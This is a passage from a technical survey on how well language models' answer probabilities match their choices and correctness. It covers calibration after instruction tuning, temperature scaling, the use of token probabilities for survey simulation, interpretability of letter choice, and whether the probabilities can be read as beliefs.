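He and colleagues compared Llama and Llama 2 base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to their instruction-tuned versions (Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat) on seven sets of questions. Every tuned model had a higher average ECE than its base model. In larger models, the difference in accuracy between the two versions shrank or reversed, while the difference in calibration remained. He and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as earlier evidence of the same contrast.

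To find the cause, they split an option's probability into two factors, the option mass and the renormalised probability. They call uncertainty in the option mass "format uncertainty" and uncertainty in the renormalised probability "answer uncertainty".

Mixing probabilities from before and after renormalisation can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model's favourite option has a renormalised probability of 0.75 and is correct 75% of the time, but the answer options together receive only 0.4 of the model's total probability. The favourite's probability before renormalisation is then 0.30, and comparing that with its 75% accuracy makes the model appear underconfident by 45 percentage points.

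When the prompt contained no examples, the base models seldom began their answers with a letter, so their probabilities for the letters were too low. With five examples showing the format, they were well calibrated. Measuring the letter's probability after an opening bracket, as in "(A)", reduced the problem even without examples, because much of the uncertainty about format was already reflected in the bracket's probability.

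The tuned models readily began their answers with a letter, but they were overconfident with or without examples. Tuning had therefore changed the answers' probabilities as well as their format.

He and colleagues then followed two models through the two stages of instruction tuning: supervised fine-tuning on good responses, then training on human or simulated preferences. In a version of Llama 7B called AlpacaFarm, confidence on MMLU rose at both stages. In Zephyr, which is based on Mistral 7B, it stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and jumped in the second stage, which used direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

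In a controlled experiment, He et al. separated the effect of training a model's reply format from the effect of training its choice of answer. They gave Llama 7B a simple task, finding the option that contained a specified word. When they trained only the format, the model's calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model with examples in its prompt. When they trained the choice of answer, the model became overconfident on MMLU, most severely with DPO. The task teaches nothing about MMLU subjects such as law or medicine, so better knowledge of those subjects cannot explain the extra confidence.

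This is good evidence that training on answers can cause overconfidence on unrelated questions. However, it comes from one small model and an artificial task, and He and colleagues describe their training schemes as a proof of concept. They do not know how to separate format from answers when training on open-ended conversations.

### Why text prediction can produce calibrated answers

A base model isn't trained to state how likely it is to be right, but its probabilities can still match how often its answers are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a 2025 paper from Apple, explains this by arguing that if they didn't match, a simple adjustment would make the model better at predicting text.

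Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of $c$ on a group of questions, and that answer is correct on a share $a$ of them. Now multiply the favourite answer's probability by $e^\tau$ and renormalise. If the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, its average becomes

$$L(\tau) = L(0) - a\tau + \ln(1 - c + c\,e^\tau)$$

At $\tau = 0$, the slope of this curve is $c - a$. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the penalty. With $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the best adjustment lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the average penalty by 0.023. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so no adjustment of this kind helps when $c = a$. The paper proves more generally that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower its penalty.

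The rest of the explanation is less certain. It assumes that training on text finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and the paper has only partial theoretical support for this. It also has to account for models writing one token at a time. To make an answer such as "Paris" less likely, a model may have to change its first token, before it has written the answer. It can do this easily only if it can tell from the question roughly how often it will give each answer.

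This last condition is easy to meet with lettered options, because the first token is the answer. It is harder when the model writes a page of reasoning first, since it may not be able to predict which answer it will reach.

The paper draws three predictions from this account:

1. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
2. Training on rewards or preferences can break calibration, because it no longer minimises the text-prediction penalty.
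3. Reasoning before the answer can break it too, even in a base model.

The tests used open-ended questions from two mathematics sets and two factual sets. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, then checked whether that group's answer was correct. This confidence measure doesn't use token probabilities directly.

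More than 650 experiments covered models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

Base models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. If 55% of a model's chains of reasoning lead to the right answer and the rest lead to different wrong answers, the most common answer is correct, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.55.

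Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, the researchers found that calibration did not improve with model size among base models that answered directly. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The two studies used different measures, and Kadavath and colleagues scored lettered options, a format small models may have struggled with more.

The researchers also compared a base version of Mistral 7B with the two stages of Zephyr. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version trained with DPO, which was badly calibrated. This matches what He and colleagues found on MMLU, but both results come from the same line of models. In AlpacaFarm and in the word-spotting experiment, supervised fine-tuning also raised confidence, even though it uses the text-prediction penalty.

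Those results do not contradict the theory, because it predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can therefore disturb the probabilities on other questions. The paper gives TruthfulQA as a case where even a base model might be miscalibrated, since common misconceptions are not representative of ordinary text. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on it, at least when the model could see the options. The theory doesn't rule out calibration in other cases, so neither this result nor a calibrated fine-tuned model would refute it.

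In a more direct test, which needed no answer key, the researchers trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. They did this for three styles of reply to the GSM8K problems. Where the add-on's predictions were closest to the actual distribution, the model also tended to be better calibrated to correctness. This supports the idea that a model has to be able to anticipate its own answers to be well calibrated, although the test covered only one family of models and one set of questions.

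### Using overconfident probabilities to decline questions

A tuned model's probabilities can rank answers by reliability even when they are too high. For example, if a model assigned 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, its probabilities would separate the two perfectly.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (final version 2025) compared answer probabilities with correctness for 15 instruction-tuned models on five sets of questions. Most models gave probabilities above 0.95 even on groups of answers that were correct only 60% of the time. The study also used the AUC to measure how well the probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

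It also tried a practical use, which was to have the software withhold any answer with a probability below a threshold. A correct answer scored 1 point, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer −2. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$$

so it is worth giving only if $p$ is above two-thirds. With a calibrated model, the threshold would simply be 0.667. With an overconfident one, an answer at 0.95 may be correct only 60% of the time and lose 0.2 points on average. The study therefore used 20 questions with known answers to choose a separate threshold for each model.

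The table gives results for seven of the models. The scores are points per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Score, all answered | Score with threshold | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.078 | 0.525 | −111.8 | −5.7 | 89.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.384 | 0.642 | −31.0 | −5.0 | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.322 | 0.693 | −25.7 | 2.8 | 36.4% |
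| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.221 | 0.756 | 2.5 | 27.9 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.224 | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.092 | 0.833 | 42.5 | 52.0 | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.167 | 0.842 | 59.9 | 61.4 | 2.2% |

Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of all 15 models, yet its probabilities were barely better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. Its score improved by more than 100 points only because the software withheld almost all of its answers, and withholding all of them would have scored zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25-point gain is more meaningful because its score started above zero.

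Across the 15 models, the AUC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.81), while calibration error was almost unrelated to it (−0.07). The study concludes that as models become more capable, their probabilities will predict correctness better but will not become better calibrated. The evidence for the claim about calibration is weaker, since the newest models tested date from 2024. Calibration can also differ greatly between similar models. Llama 3.1 70B was only slightly more accurate than Llama 3 70B, but its calibration error was less than half as large.

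The study describes the probabilities as consistently overconfident, but overconfidence cannot explain all of GPT-4o's error. If the bins are of equal size and a model is overconfident in every one, its calibration error equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. For GPT-4o, that difference cannot exceed 0.134, because confidence cannot exceed 1. The reported error is 0.167, so the model must have been underconfident in some bins.

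With only 20 questions, luck can also affect the threshold. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with a threshold based on 10 questions, 61.4 with 20, and 66.1 with half of all the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.8, 18.0 and 17.7, respectively. A researcher with a few hundred labelled questions would do well to use them all.

The study also tried the raw logit of the answer letter. This lowered the AUC for Llama 3.1 70B from 0.833 to 0.674, although it helped a few of the other models. The drop may have occurred because a raw logit can vary between questions even when the model favours its answer equally strongly.

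All these answers came from greedy decoding, so the study does not show how often a model would have repeated them when sampling.

### Repairing the probabilities with a temperature

Temperature scaling, the repair that Kadavath and colleagues used, applies one temperature to the logits on every question. Researchers usually choose the temperature by fitting it to questions with known answers. For $M$ such questions, they look for the temperature that minimises

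$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

where $p_{i,y_i}(T)$ is the probability of the correct option on question $i$ at temperature $T$. This is the same penalty as in text prediction. Wrong answers with high probabilities add a great deal to it, so for an overconfident model the best temperature is above 1.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so the top answer and the accuracy of greedy decoding stay the same. With two options, the order of the questions by confidence also stays the same, so the AUC is unchanged. With four options, that order can change. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and another has 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005. At a temperature of 1, the model is more confident on the first question. At a temperature of 2, its confidence is 0.39 on the first and 0.46 on the second.

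A single temperature can fail to calibrate a model that is overconfident by different amounts on different tasks. For example, a model might give one of two options a probability of 0.95 on every question, when that option is correct 70% of the time on one task and 90% on another. The next table shows how far the rescaled probability is above or below the share of correct answers.

| Temperature | Rescaled probability | Gap where 70% are correct | Gap where 90% are correct |
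|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| 1.34 | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 2.12 | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3.47 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.20 |

Fitting one temperature to equal numbers of questions from both tasks gives 2.12. The pooled ECE is then zero, although the probabilities are wrong by 10 percentage points on each task.

He and colleagues encountered this problem with Llama 2 Chat 70B. A temperature of 2.5 for every task was a strong baseline, because the model was generally overconfident, but the best temperature differed widely between tasks. Fitting a separate temperature to five labelled questions per task was also unreliable, and on one set of science questions it was worse than no correction.

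Five questions are too few because a model's accuracy on them can easily be far from its true accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time will answer all five correctly about 17% of the time. When that happens, the penalty keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so fitting the temperature would make an overconfident model even more confident. He et al. put the five questions into prompts in all 120 possible orders, which produced more predictions but still covered only five questions.

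Their solution was to fit the tuned model's probabilities to those of its base model, instead of to the correct answers. For each task, they chose the temperature that minimised

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_i^{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{tuned}}(T)\bigr)$$

The base model gives a probability for every option, so each question provides more information than a correct answer, which identifies only the right option. Using the base model's probabilities was the only tested method that improved calibration on all the tasks. It works only if the base model is available and well calibrated on the task, which excludes most commercial models.

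Newer methods change the training instead. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* cites two from 2025. One calibrates the reward used in training on human feedback, and the other fine-tunes an already aligned model with calibration as an aim. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, described earlier, also changes the training, by modifying how the model learns from preferences. Retraining takes far more computation than fitting one number, but it can correct errors that differ from task to task.

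### Why rescaled probabilities no longer match the choices

Like the corrections for letter preference, temperature scaling usually changes only the reported probabilities, and the software still samples from the original ones. In the question about Australia, scaling with a temperature of 2.5 lowers the reported probability of Sydney from 0.644 to 0.413, but a model sampled at a temperature of 1 still chooses Sydney in about 64% of runs. Comparing the reported probability with how often the model chooses Sydney would then show a gap of 23 percentage points caused entirely by the scaling.

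Sampling at 2.5 as well would close the gap, but the model would give more wrong answers. Suppose a test consists of many questions with these same logits, and the probabilities at 2.5 match the share of correct answers for every option. The choice of decoding rule then has these effects:

| Decoding rule | Frequency of the most probable option | Gap from the rescaled 0.413 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
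| Greedy | 1 | 0.587 | 41.3% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.644 | 0.231 | 35.2% |
| Sampling at temperature 2.5 | 0.413 | 0 | 29.7% |

The rescaled probabilities are equally well calibrated to correctness in all three rows. The rule that gives the most accurate answers also produces the largest gap between those probabilities and the model's choices.

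## What the measure can show about a model

A rescaled probability helps a user decide how far to trust an answer. Researchers who study the model usually start from the original probabilities. They treat them as a record of the model's opinions, use them to trace an answer through the network, or take them as a sign of what the model believes. If the probabilities agree with the model's choices, that is a good reason to use them to predict further choices, but it gives very little support for calling them beliefs.

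### Probabilities in place of repeated runs

Reading a probability takes one query, whereas measuring a choice frequency can take hundreds. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) justifies this shortcut on the grounds that token probabilities may approximate how often each answer would appear across many identical queries. For single-letter answers sampled at a temperature of 1, this holds automatically. The probabilities also reveal rare answers that a small sample can miss. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) calculate that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the chance is still 59%.

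Studies of model opinions adopted the shortcut early. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the standard method as renormalising the next-token probabilities of the option letters. When the total probability of those letters is low, this method carries the risks already described.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, used the shortcut with more safeguards. They tested whether seven models would keep a number that the prompt had already filled in. In one game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 points from a shared resource. In the other, each player contributes between 0 and 30 points to a common fund. For a default value $d$, they calculated

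$$\text{net pull} = P(d \mid \text{default } d \text{ shown}) - P(d \mid \text{no default})$$

The study left out cases where the visible probabilities of valid answers added up to less than 0.90. It ran the GPT models with reasoning switched off, because reasoning would have changed the probabilities.

In the resource game, the average pull was 0.70 when the prompt described the value as pre-filled and 0.42 when it invited the model to choose any number it preferred. When the default was 18, Llama 3.3 70B gave 18 a probability of 0.99 with neutral wording and 0.00 with the more permissive wording. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that how strongly a default affects the output depends mainly on the wording rather than the model. Their contribution game fits this conclusion less well, since GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B had a pull near zero whatever the wording, while the other five models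 had a substantial pull.

The 0.90 rule makes the probabilities a reasonable substitute for sampling. Under the limits given earlier, a choice frequency at a temperature of 1 can exceed its probability by at most 10 percentage points. But the API showed only the five most probable tokens at each position. If a model with one token per number gave all 31 numbers equal probability, the visible total would be 0.16 and the rule would exclude the case. The remaining cases therefore over-represent models with a clear favourite. The results also apply only to models that answer without reasoning first.

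### Sampled answers, stated distributions and human opinion

A researcher can also get a distribution by having the model write out many answers or state the percentages. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared these methods on the same survey questions, which covered politics, global issues and books. They told each model which group of people to represent, then measured the total variation distance between the model's distribution and that of the group's real answers.

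| Model | Option probabilities | Option probabilities after temperature scaling | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

A uniform guess would score 0.363, so the unscaled option probabilities were worse than guessing uniformly. Temperature scaling halved GPT-4's distance but hardly changed Llama's, which suggests that sharpness was not the only thing wrong with Llama's probabilities. Part of the distance for the written sequences is due to chance, because 30 draws from the correct distribution would still be 0.115 away from it on average.

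Meister and colleagues conclude that option probabilities underestimate how well models can match human opinion. That is right if the goal is to find out how well a model can describe a group. But if a simulation asks GPT-4 for one letter per imaginary person, in a separate call at a temperature of 1, the option probabilities predict its output, and the 0.550 is a fair estimate of the simulation's error. A sequence of 30 answers in one reply can't replace those calls, because earlier answers in a reply can influence later ones.

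Newer results are mostly similar. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models' stated distributions with their repeated individual answers on nine tasks. For most general-purpose models, the stated distributions were closer to human data. For models built specifically to imitate human behaviour, the sampled answers tended to be closer. One of these models, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

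In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) advise against using token probabilities at all. They simulated 32 million answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany, using ten open models and eight methods. Making the model write one valid option in a fixed format predicted individual answers better than first-token probabilities did, raising the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.15 to 0.24 on three of the four surveys. The fixed format was also more stable when the order or labels of the options changed. Agreement between the largest models' answers was 0.74, compared with 0.27 for first-token probabilities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

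Their evidence doesn't fully support their advice. In the individual test, they counted invalid replies as wrong, and the token methods produced more invalid replies, so some of the difference comes from low option mass. For the answers of whole groups, no method was significantly better than first-token probabilities on the 2016 US election survey, and three were significantly worse.

Shen and colleagues used 206 questions from the World Values Survey to compare the probabilities of the option letters, scores for the full option texts, and ten sampled replies. Changing the prompt style or rearranging the options changed the answers under all three methods. The full-text scores changed least, but some of that stability may come from calculating them as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which flattens the distribution. If each text has four tokens and the last three are certain,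 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.63 and 0.37, exactly as they would at a temperature of 4. Flatter distributions tend to show smaller changes. Sampling makes the answers look less stable, because with only ten runs chance alone shifts the frequencies considerably.

The same distance can mean different things depending on how it is calculated. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), the base model gave the listed answers almost no probability. Without renormalisation, this limits the total variation distance to 0.5. When the study instead grouped 100 generated answers by meaning and normalised the shares, the distance was 1 on about 30% of questions, because none of the generated answers matched a listed one.

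These studies score models against people, so their figures don't show how far a model's probabilities are from its own choices.

### When a probability is supposed to be a population share

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that directly returns a probability for each answer option. They asked it to predict the recorded answer of a randomly drawn survey respondent, so each probability should equal the share of respondents who gave that answer.

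On six questions, Jev's overall errors ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points. A question with a small overall error could still have large errors within groups. The 1.9-point error was on a question about whether men and women have similar abilities at work. Jev predicted that 16% of men who said they had traditional values would call the sexes similar, but the survey found 56%. For women with traditional values, it predicted 19.7%, and the survey found 62.4%. Telling Jev about the respondent's values therefore made its predictions worse.

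Wu and Xiao also describe a check that needs no survey data. A researcher can simulate a person's answers to two questions by predicting the answer to B and then using it to predict C, or by starting with C. If the probabilities describe one population, both orders must produce the same combinations of answers. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two resulting distributions, $D$ the total variation distance between them, and $H$ the true distribution. Then

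$$\max\{\text{TV}(P,H),\ \text{TV}(Q,H)\} \ge \frac{D}{2}$$

If $D$ is 0.2, at least one order must be wrong by 0.1 or more. Jev's two orders disagreed in both cases that Wu and Xiao tried. Agreement would have been weaker evidence, because both orders can share the same error.

### Logit differences as a measure of internal causes

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's output from the computations inside the network. Its usual measure for a multiple-choice question is the difference between two letters' logits:

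$$z_A - z_B = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

The probabilities of other tokens don't affect it. Logits are also convenient because, apart from a final normalisation step, each is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network.

The same property means that a large change in the difference need not change what the model writes. In the earlier example where "The" had a logit of 10, raising the logit of A from 2 to 5 raises its renormalised probability from 0.644 to 0.973, but the share of replies that open with A rises only from 0.03% to 0.67%. Also, as with rounding errors, the same change in a logit moves a probability near 0.5 much further than one near 0 or 1.

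Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, therefore recorded both logits and probabilities when they traced how three small models choose a letter. They used MMLU, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and an easy task of their own. For example, a prompt in that task includes the fact that corn is yellow, and the model only has to pick the letter beside "yellow".

Their main method, activation patching, has three steps:

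1. Run the model on a question whose correct answer is A.
2. Move the correct text to B, run the model again, and save its internal values.
3. Repeat the first run with one layer's values at the last token replaced by the saved ones, and see whether the answer becomes B.

The instruction-tuned Olmo 7B processes text in 32 stages, called layers. On the colour task, replacing the output of a layer before layer 24 did not change the letter, but replacing the output of layer 24 switched it. Later layers did not reverse the switch. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier in the text, and a single one in layer 24 accounted for the effect.

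They also applied the model's final output step to the values at each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The chosen letter gained most at layers 26 and 29. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 attention heads had a noticeable effect on any answer letter. The multi-layer perceptrons, the other main components of each layer, raised all four letters without favouring one. When the prompt labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate layers first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels at layer 29.

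Checkpoints from the Olmo base model's training show why logit differences and accuracy should be measured separately. On the colour task, accuracy rose from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, but the logit difference kept growing long afterwards. Greedy answers would have looked nearly the same during this later period, even though the option probabilities were changing a great deal.

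The patching tests used only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. They show how a correct answer forms, but provide little evidence about questions on which the model divides its probability between options.

### Whether the network marks the correct option

One hypothesis about these internal computations is that the network stores a correctness score at the end of each option, then copies the letter of the option with the best score. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post on an online forum, argues that this can't be the main mechanism. These models process text from left to right, so the values at one token cannot depend on later tokens. If the prompt lists the options before the question, the network can't score an option as it reads it, because it hasn't read the question yet. If the question is which of two hands wins at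 rock-paper-scissors, the network can't score the first hand before it reads the second.

Some models still answer correctly when the options come before the question. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 98.6% on easy science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In three combinations of model and question set, nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the correct letter in both layouts.

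The argument about order is sound, but the evidence from attention heads doesn't rule out a partial role for a correctness score. The experiment used only combinations with at least 90% accuracy in both layouts, which favours models that don't need such a score. Elsewhere accuracy dropped a lot between layouts, as with Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one set of questions. According to the post itself, a list of heads with direct effects gives an incomplete picture, and a network could use a correctness score in some cases.

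### Steering measured on answer letters

Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers, called a vector, to a network's internal values to change its behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from answer letters. They took the internal values at the letter for one behaviour, subtracted those at the letter for its opposite, and averaged the differences over many questions. The vectors changed both which letter the model chose and what it wrote in open-ended replies.

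Despite that success, the letter is not a reliable substitute for the reply. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used logit differences and found that a vector's effect varied widely between questions, partly because of biases unrelated to the behaviour. A vector that favours "A" would look effective on any test where A always stands for the behaviour. Swapping the letters exposes this bias. To find out whether the vector also changes ordinary text, the researcher has to sample open-ended replies with and without it.

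### Where confidence forms

How well a model's answer probabilities match its choices depends only on the last layer, because the software samples answers from that layer's output. Two studies examined earlier layers to see how the network produces its level of confidence.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which are neurons in the last layer that have large weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. They found these neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The neurons work through the final normalisation, which divides the model's internal values by their standard deviation. An entropy neuron adds to those values in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. This increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else.

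The effect resembles a higher temperature. If a neuron doubled the variance, the logits would shrink by a factor of about 1.41, and the probability of Sydney in the first example would fall from 0.644 to 0.539. The order of the options would stay the same, but sampled answers would change, which doesn't happen when a researcher rescales the probabilities after the model has produced them.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value, once with the normalisation free to change and once with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's prediction error was about the same in both cases. For the six entropy neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the normalisation was held constant. They also found "token frequency neurons", which shift the output towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. Such neurons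 might contribute to a preference for common letters such as A, but the study did not test this.

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured calibration to correctness at every layer, mainly on MMLU. In Microsoft's small model Phi-2, accuracy rose from layer 22 and levelled off at about layer 26. The ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell towards the final layer. The model's confidence therefore kept changing after its top answer had largely settled. Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B followed similar patterns.

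Joshi and colleagues then averaged the changes that Phi-2's last three layers make to its internal values, and added more of that average change. This lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy, including on question sets they had not used to compute the average. The method did not work on Mistral or Llama 2. Temperature scaling can also lower the ECE without changing the top answer, so the result doesn't show that the network has a special mechanism for correctness.

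The two studies differ on how much the model's confidence depends on the directions that the output step nearly ignores. When Joshi and colleagues removed the weakest 5% to 15% of the output step's components, the ECE changed only slightly and did not consistently rise or fall. They conclude that many layers shape the model's confidence and that the entropy neurons' mechanism has a secondary role.

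### Models that predict their own answers

A model's forecast of its own answer is a third quantity, alongside the option probability and the choice frequency. It differs from the stated distributions above, which describe other people or the odds in a prompt. GPT-4o could state a 70/30 split and still choose the more likely side in every call, so a correct statement of the odds would have been a poor forecast of its own choices.

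An accurate forecast doesn't show that a model has access to its own computations. A model that answers A on 95% of questions can be right 95% of the time by always forecasting A. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a stricter control. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which they took as evidence of introspection. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

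*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared models' answers about language with the probabilities they give to text. In 21 open models, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. These models had no special training in self-prediction, so the two results can both be right. In a comparable test with option letters, the model would forecast how often it chooses each letter, and the forecast would be checked to see whether it is closer to the model's own frequency than to that of a near copy.

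### From probability to belief

The case for treating option probabilities as beliefs rests on how well they track the truth. Base models that answer directly are often calibrated to correctness, and even the inflated probabilities of instruction-tuned models can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The network must therefore carry information about which answer is correct, and the probabilities express part of it. On one philosophical view, a belief is just a stable tendency to answer and act as if something were true. If a model favours the same answer across wordings and tasks, then on this view there is no reason to deny that it believes that answer.

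The case against reading a model's output probabilities as its beliefs starts with examples where they plainly mean something else. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered "heads" to every request for a coin flip and "4" to every request for a dice roll. It would be odd to conclude that the models believe every die lands on 4. Wagner and Abend offer a simpler reading, that an output probability reflects what to write.

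Those who treat a model's answer probabilities as degrees of belief can reply that a request for a dice roll isn't a question of fact, but the effect of option order is harder for them to explain. If a model gives the same answer a probability of 0.9 when it is listed first and 0.3 when it is listed second, the two probabilities can't both measure a single degree of belief.

Agreement between a model's probabilities and its choices can't settle the dispute, because an untrained network shows the same agreement. Experiments that test whether the probabilities behave as beliefs should in other respects are more informative. Reordering and rewording test whether the probabilities are stable. Wu and Xiao's comparison of two prediction orders tests whether they are consistent with each other. Jev failed that test, although its task was to predict other people's answers.

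Shen and colleagues tested whether the values a model expresses in a survey predict its attitude to particular actions. In one scenario, a person's spouse suggests moving elderly parents into their home. The model rated two possible responses, and the researchers compared the ratings with its survey answers about the importance of family. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. Sampled text gave higher correlations for two Qwen models, at around 0.4. These results are evidence against treating the survey probabilities as settled values, but the models only rated the actions, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the scenarios. A more direct test would give the model many chances to take the action itself and compare how often it does so with the probability it gave in the survey.
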